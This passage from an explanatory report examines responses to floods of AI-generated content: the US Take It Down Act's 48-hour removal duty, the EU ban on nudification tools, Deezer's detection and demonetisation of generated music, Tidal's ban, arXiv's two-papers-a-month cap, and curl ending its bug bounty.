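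### Removal within 48 hours

In May 2025, seven months before the Grok episode, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which is separate from NCMEC's service of the same name. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It gave platforms a year to set up a way for victims to request removal. Since 19 May 2026, a platform has had to remove an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request or face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). The duty covers websites, apps and services that carry material from users, according to *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) by the law firm Orrick.

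The 48-hour deadline is shorter than the 2.6 days that NCMEC's notices took on average in 2025, and it also applies to images of adults, which NCMEC's service does not cover. A platform can find identical copies with the simplest kind of hash. Altered copies are harder to find because only a perceptual hash would recognise them, and the wording about identical copies may not require platforms to look for them. A newly generated image of the same person needs a new request, which starts another 48-hour period.

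The Act would have been a weak remedy against Grok. Each victim would have had to find the image and file a request. At CCDH's estimate of 190 sexualised images a minute, Grok would have posted about 550,000 more in the time the Act allows for removing one image.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal duty, wrote in May to 12 companies that sell "nudify" tools. FTC lawyers objected that the companies appeared to have no process for victims to request removal. They did not object to the tools themselves, because the removal duty concerns what a platform hosts. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how victims can report platforms that ignore a request. The number of requests platforms receive, and the share they meet within 48 hours, would show whether the deadline works.

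### Banning the tools

The European Union chose to regulate the generators. Its ban on nudification tools is part of the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU's AI Act that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, some weeks before Grok's feature appeared. Lawmakers and member states agreed on the ban in May 2026, after what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes as global outrage over Grok. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reports that the regulation came into force on 27 July. The ban began to apply on 2 December, 338 days after Grok's feature appeared.

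The ban agreed by EU bodies covers two kinds of product, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Nobody may put an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of creating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, or without reasonable safety measures to prevent it from creating them. The second rule is the one that could apply to a general chatbot such as Grok, whose makers can say that it has many other uses. Much will depend on which safety measures regulators consider reasonable.

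NCMEC began tracking AI-related reports in January 2023, which is a fair marker for when the tools had become common enough to cause trouble.

| Event | Date | Time since January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act signed | May 2025 | 2 years 4 months |
| Grok's editing feature appears | 29 December 2025 | almost 3 years |
| 48-hour removal duty begins | 19 May 2026 | 3 years 4 months |
| EU ban begins to apply | 2 December 2026 | 3 years 11 months |

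Laws take longer than software changes, and the EU moved quickly by its own standards because a suitable bill was already under discussion. Still, the makers of these tools had almost four years before the ban applied. X had technical limits in place 16 days after Grok's editing feature appeared, more than ten months before the ban applied.

Bans on tools also face legal objections that requirements to remove content mostly avoid. Minnesota passed its own nudification law, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, argues that nudification apps deserve condemnation but that xAI is probably right because the law is drafted so broadly.

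The EU's ban leaves a gap because the AI Act's rules generally don't apply to people who use a system privately. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home is therefore a matter for criminal law. According to the IWF, AI-generated abuse material is not yet illegal in every member state, and the directive that would make it so has not yet passed.

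## Mass uploads: music services and arXiv

Most generated uploads break no law. A generated song or scientific paper rarely hurts anyone by itself, and hash lists and takedown rules don't apply to it. The problem is the quantity of uploads, which is far higher than in 2022 at both music streaming services and arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. Their defences have developed differently because the music services can leave most of the checking to software, while arXiv relies on volunteers.

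### How Deezer recognises a generated song

The French streaming service Deezer labels tracks generated entirely by a model. In 2025, its researchers explained why this labelling is possible. A typical music generator produces a compressed description of a song, then expands it into a sound wave in several stages. Each stage raises the number of values per second, often by inserting zeros between existing values and smoothing the result with a learned filter.

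Inserting zeros has a side effect. If the signal had *f* values per second, the stretched version contains copies of its spectrum (the strength of the sound at each frequency) centred on every multiple of *f*. A steady offset in the original signal, which has a frequency of zero, therefore reappears as a row of narrow spikes:

spikes at f, 2f, 3f, … up to half the new rate

Smoothing weakens the spikes but seldom removes them completely. If the last stage goes from 11,025 values per second to 44,100, the rate used on CDs, it can leave spikes at 11,025 and 22,050 hertz. Earlier stages can add others that are closer together.

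A detector averages the spectrum over the whole song, subtracts the smooth background and looks for spikes at the expected positions. Listeners wouldn't notice these spikes, but they stand out in the average. Their positions depend on the generator's design, not on the melody or the training data, so songs from one version of a generator share a pattern. This method was right more than 99% of the time in several of the researchers' tests, which included music from the commercial generators Suno and Udio.

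Generated text is much harder to recognise than generated music. A three-minute song at CD quality contains about 16 million values, which leaves plenty of room for a faint pattern, while an email may contain 200 words. Anyone can reword an email without harming it, but an uploader who wants to hide the spikes has to alter the sound without spoiling it. Most generated music also comes from a few popular generators, whereas detectors for phishing and social media have to deal with many more models, including ones that people run at home.

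The advantage could shrink. In 2024 the same researchers trained a detector that was 99.8% accurate in the laboratory, but warned that it could fail when somebody changed the pitch or added noise, or when a song came from an unfamiliar generator. A new generator with a different design would leave spikes in different places, or perhaps none. The method recognises only generated sound, so it would miss a song that a model composed but people performed and recorded.

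Deezer says it filters 99.9% of AI-made music, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026). Like Gmail's identical figure, this can't include generated tracks the company never recognised. False positives are less of a problem here than in hate speech detection because generated tracks are so common. If half of all uploads are generated and the detector makes one mistake in 1,000 for both generated and human-made tracks, 99.9% of its flags will be correct. At Deezer's current volume, it would still mislabel about 90 human-made tracks a day.

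### Half the uploads and little of the listening

Deezer has published its count of generated tracks every few months since it began using the detector in January 2025.

| Date | Generated tracks a day | Share of new uploads |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
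| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on the busiest days |

Based on the two columns, the number of other tracks was about 90,000 a day in January 2025 (10,000 / 0.10 − 10,000) and about 95,000 in April 2026. Human musicians, or at least people whose music the detector doesn't flag, upload about as much as before, and the added generated tracks have nearly doubled the total.

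Few people choose to play generated tracks. PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reports that they account for 1–3% of listening on Deezer, and that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 may have been fraudulent, meaning that somebody used software or paid accounts to play them. If the fraudulent share is still that high, real listeners playing generated music account for 0.15–0.45% of all streams. Comparing this with generated music's half of uploads exaggerates the lack of interest, since new tracks compete with decades of older music and most new songs by human musicians also get few plays. Generated music's share of streams is also rising, from Deezer's estimate of only about 0.5% in mid-2025.

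Generated music can reach many people even if it makes up a small share of listening. In November 2026 Deezer published an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully generated music, while Deezer's own data showed that 57% had some. If both figures described the same people, at least 31% of them (74 + 57 − 100) would be mistaken. Since 80% of those surveyed wanted labels on all AI music, many listeners would probably consider it a harm not to know that a song was generated, even if they liked it.

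### Removing the reward

Most mass uploaders want royalties. Streaming services typically pay from a common pool, in proportion to plays:

payment to an artist = pool × artist's streams / all paid streams

A fake stream therefore takes money from every other artist. Suppose a service divides $1 million among 200 million streams, 2% of those streams are of generated tracks, and 85% of that 2% are fraudulent. If the service pays for every stream, the fraudsters collect $17,000. If it removes the fake streams before dividing the money, the $17,000 goes to everyone else.

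Generated music lets fraudsters spread fake plays across many songs. A billion streams of one unknown song would attract attention, but 10,000 streams of each of 100,000 songs might not. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with using hundreds of thousands of generated songs to collect more than $10 million in royalties. In an email quoted in the indictment, Smith calculated that 1,040 automated accounts, each playing 636 songs a day at half a cent per play, could earn about $3,300 a day.

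Those figures give a rough idea of how much fraud a service has to stop. Each of Smith's accounts would earn about $95 a month. If a subscription costs $10, the scheme loses money once the service refuses to pay for more than about 89% of fake plays (1 − 10/95). A service can therefore make the fraud unprofitable without catching every fake play or blocking any uploads. It can also check plays of generated tracks more strictly than others, because its detector has already identified those tracks and most of their streams are fake.

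Deezer withholds royalties for fraudulent plays and also keeps generated tracks out of its automatic recommendations and editorial playlists, according to Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*. This removes the other source of income, plays by listeners who would never search for an unknown song but may well play one that appears in a mix. By October 2026 Deezer had excluded more than 42 million tracks in this way, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). Before the end of the year, it plans to add a switch that also hides generated music from searches.

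None of this has slowed the uploads, which have grown about ninefold since January 2025. Deezer is a small part of the market, and most uploaders reach it through distributors, companies that send each track to many services. If any of those services pays, uploaders have no reason to leave Deezer out, so Deezer still has to store and scan the tracks. In July 2026 it began deleting generated tracks that had fake plays or had not been played for at least six months. Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*, describes this as part of the company's response to generated tracks passing half of daily uploads.

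Withholding royalties also does little against impersonation. A fake album on a real singer's page misleads fans whether or not the uploader gets paid, so services have to find and remove it.

### Spotify and Tidal

Spotify, the largest service, has concentrated on spam in general. It said in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in the previous 12 months, about 205,000 a day. The total includes duplicates and tracks cut artificially short to collect more royalties, so it isn't a count of generated music, and it rises when spammers upload more. Since 2024 Spotify has also paid nothing for a track with fewer than 1,000 streams in the past year. This makes it much harder to earn money by spreading fake plays across many songs, because 100,000 songs would need at least 100 million plays for all of them to earn anything. The rule also takes a few dollars from honest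 musicians with small audiences.

Tidal, a smaller service owned by Block, has gone further. It used to accept generated music but label it and pay no royalties. On 24 November 2026 it announced that from 9 December it would reject and remove any wholly generated track and forbid distributors to deliver them. Tracks that musicians made with some help from AI can stay. *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026) reports that 43% of the tracks Tidal received in the previous 90 days were wholly generated, and more than 60% on 6 November. Tidal had also taken down more than 65,000 tracks that it suspected of impersonating artists.

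The number of removals will be far larger, at 29 million tracks according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Tidal is banning AI-generated music entirely*, or roughly 27 million according to Resnikoff (2026) in *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music*. Spotify and Apple Music only label generated music, according to MobileSyrup's *Tidal to ban AI-generated music in December* (2026).

A ban makes each detection error more harmful. When Deezer mislabels a human-made song, the musician loses recommendations but fans can still find the song, whereas Tidal would delete it. If Tidal's catalogue held 100 million human-made tracks and the detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000, the purge would remove 100,000 of them. That would be only about 0.3% of all removals, so Tidal could truthfully call the purge very accurate even though thousands of musicians had lost songs. A quick appeal to a human reviewer would limit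 the damage.

The ban also gives uploaders more reason to disguise their tracks than they had when the only penalty was a label and no royalties. Adding a sung line to a generated song may make it an AI-assisted track, and Tidal will have to decide how much human work is enough. But making distributors responsible could stop tracks before they reach any service. Distributors know who uploads 5,000 songs a week, and using a better generator doesn't hide that pattern.

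### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

arXiv can't pay its submitters less, because it pays them nothing. They want the listing itself, which brings readers and a public record that they published. Volunteers with expertise in each field check every submission before it goes online. They don't referee papers, but they decide whether each one is in the right category and is likely to interest researchers.

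According to Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), monthly submissions to arXiv rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. They grew about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. The growth began before ChatGPT, but the recent acceleration is hard to explain without AI. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category have grown more than sixfold in two years.

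Some of this growth is good news, because AI helps researchers write code, analyse data and finish papers faster. arXiv permits these uses if authors disclose them. But its moderators also see more papers with little content, and more single studies split into several papers. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a relatively small proportion of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers can wait for days or weeks.

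Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has let each person submit at most two papers per calendar month and have at most three under consideration at once, across all subjects. 闻 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, explains that a rejected paper still counts towards the monthly limit because moderators have spent time on it, but a paper that the submitter withdraws before it appears does not. Each paper counts only against the person who submits it, not the co-authors. arXiv calls the rule a stopgap while it works out what a reasonable pace is and improves its moderation tools.

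arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, which had the same number of weekdays (22). Monthly growth over the past two years has averaged just under 3%, so the author cap had no visible effect on the total.

A cap affects only people who would otherwise exceed it, and there may not be many of them. In an invented example, 31,000 people submit one paper in a month, 3,000 submit two and 670 submit five, a total of 40,350. If everyone obeys the cap, arXiv loses 2,010 papers, or 5%. Co-authors can submit some of those papers instead, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do. If they submit half of them, the fall is about 2.5%, which one month of ordinary growth would hide.

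The total is also the wrong measure of whether the cap works, because the cap is supposed to save moderators' time. If Dietterich is right about where that time goes, losing 2,000 papers from the heaviest submitters could save more of it than losing 2,000 at random. The number of support tickets would be a better measure. Staff and moderators dealt with almost 9,000 in September, and arXiv could publish the figure each month.

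### A minute to write and longer to check

Writing a paper used to take weeks. This incidentally protected moderators, because few people could produce enough bad papers to be a nuisance, and those who spent weeks on a paper usually believed in it. In February 2026, as 闻 retells a story from the journal *Nature*, the researcher Raphael Wimmer used an AI tool called Prism to write up, in 54 seconds, an experiment that never took place.

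Checking is quick too when nothing looks wrong. arXiv's guide for *Volunteer Moderators* says that a typical day may involve screening ten papers in about ten minutes. The expensive papers are those that need a closer look. For *N* papers, the moderators' time is

time = N × (t + h × T)

where *t* is the quick check, *h* is the share of papers that moderators hold back and *T* is the time each of those takes. Suppose that somebody generates 100 papers, that moderators hold back 30% and that each of these takes 20 minutes:

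| | Time |
|---|---|
| Generating 100 papers at 54 seconds each | 1 hour 30 minutes of computer time |
| Quick check of all 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Closer look at 30 | 10 hours |
| Total for the moderators | 11 hours 40 minutes |

Because the submitter can leave the computer running and do something else, a few minutes of their attention can take up more than 11 hours of moderators' time. With a limit of two papers a month, the same submitter would take up about 14 minutes. Someone with fifty accounts could restore the original burden, so a cap needs some check on who may open an account.

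The same arithmetic suggests that the quick check isn't arXiv's main problem. Screening September's submissions at a minute each would have taken about 670 hours, which hundreds of volunteers can manage. Assuming 15 minutes each, the 9,000 support tickets would have taken 2,250 hours. Steinn Sigurðsson of arXiv told CERN Courier that the rejection rate has climbed, but the number of submissions held for review has climbed faster.

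Generated prose makes this worse because it weakens the clues used in a quick check. A muddled abstract or badly formatted references used to suggest a weak paper. Models write tidy abstracts for good and bad papers alike, so moderators have to read further to tell them apart. Rejections at arXiv began to climb in 2023, according to data that its founder, Paul Ginsparg, shared with a researcher at Data & Society, a research institute. The rise shows that moderators still recognise many bad papers, but not how many they miss.

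Deezer faces the same flood of cheap uploads as arXiv, but it can handle them more easily because computers do the checking. Scanning 90,000 extra songs a day costs little per song, and Deezer can buy more computers, whereas arXiv relies on volunteer physicists and can't get more of them just by spending more. Software already flags some arXiv papers for review and could take over some of the other checks. But judging whether a paper contributes something new is much harder than detecting whether a model made the sound in a recording. Detecting generated text wouldn't settle that question, since arXiv accepts good papers written with AI.

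### Who pays for rationing

Submission caps have almost no effect on honest newcomers, and someone with one paper to post may even benefit if the queue gets shorter. The caps mainly restrict honest people who publish a lot, especially those who work alone and have no co-authors to submit for them. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has in effect tied the monthly output of science to the spare time of its volunteers, when one person with AI tools and automated experiments can go from question to result in days. That is a fair description, but without a cap the moderators' time would still be limited, and whoever submitted most would use most of it. Moderators already restricted heavy submitters at their own discretion before October. A published rule treats everyone alike, although it counts five good papers the same as five bad ones.

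Submission fees would let heavy users through if they paid. At $10 a paper, 100 generated papers would cost $1,000, which could pay for staff. But $10 means much more to a student in a poor country than to a well-funded laboratory or a company that wants its name on many papers. A refundable deposit, lost only if moderators reject the paper, would be fairer. With a $50 deposit, an author whose papers are rejected 4% of the time would lose an average of $2 a paper, and one whose papers are rejected 80% of the time would lose $40. However, each rejection would then become a dispute about money, which could easily create more support tickets than the deposit prevented.

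Since 2024 Spotify has charged labels and distributors for tracks with blatant fake streaming, so the companies that accepted the uploader as a customer pay. arXiv's nearest equivalent to a distributor is a university, but many authors aren't affiliated with one.

Vouching makes it harder for newcomers to submit papers. Since January 2026 a new author has needed an endorsement from somebody who already publishes on arXiv, where an academic email address used to be enough. A doctoral student can ask a supervisor. An amateur, or a researcher at a small institution whose colleagues don't use arXiv, has to persuade a stranger to spend time on a paper that may be worthless. Endorsers now do some of the checking that moderators used to do. Established authors could also start to sell or lend their endorsements, as happens with advertising accounts.

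**Reputation** systems penalise people for what they have submitted. In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit obviously AI-generated work, 404 Media reported. Suspended authors can ask to return, but arXiv may first require peer-reviewed work, and it typically lifts the restrictions after three such papers. This is the best targeted of the four remedies because it does not affect careful authors, however often they publish. But moderators must first find evidence, and the ban covers only obvious cases. Leftover chatbot phrases and invented references are easy to prove, but it is harder to show that a plausibly described experiment never happened. Bans also do little to deter people with no reputation to lose, so they work better combined with vouching.

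curl, a free program that transfers data and runs inside billions of devices, gives a further example. Its developers used to pay people who found security flaws. In 2025, according to its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, fewer than 5% of the reports they received described a real flaw, down from more than 15% in earlier years, and many of the others were fluent AI inventions. Each one took the small team hours to disprove. The team stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

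Like Deezer, the curl team removed the reward but still accepts submissions, so anyone can report a flaw. Honest researchers, who had earned more than $100,000 from the programme since 2019, lost that income. By the spring Stenberg was receiving far fewer junk reports. Better models may explain this as much as the end of payments, because Stenberg was also receiving a great many good reports, most of them on flaws found with the help of AI, and was still spending hours a day on them.
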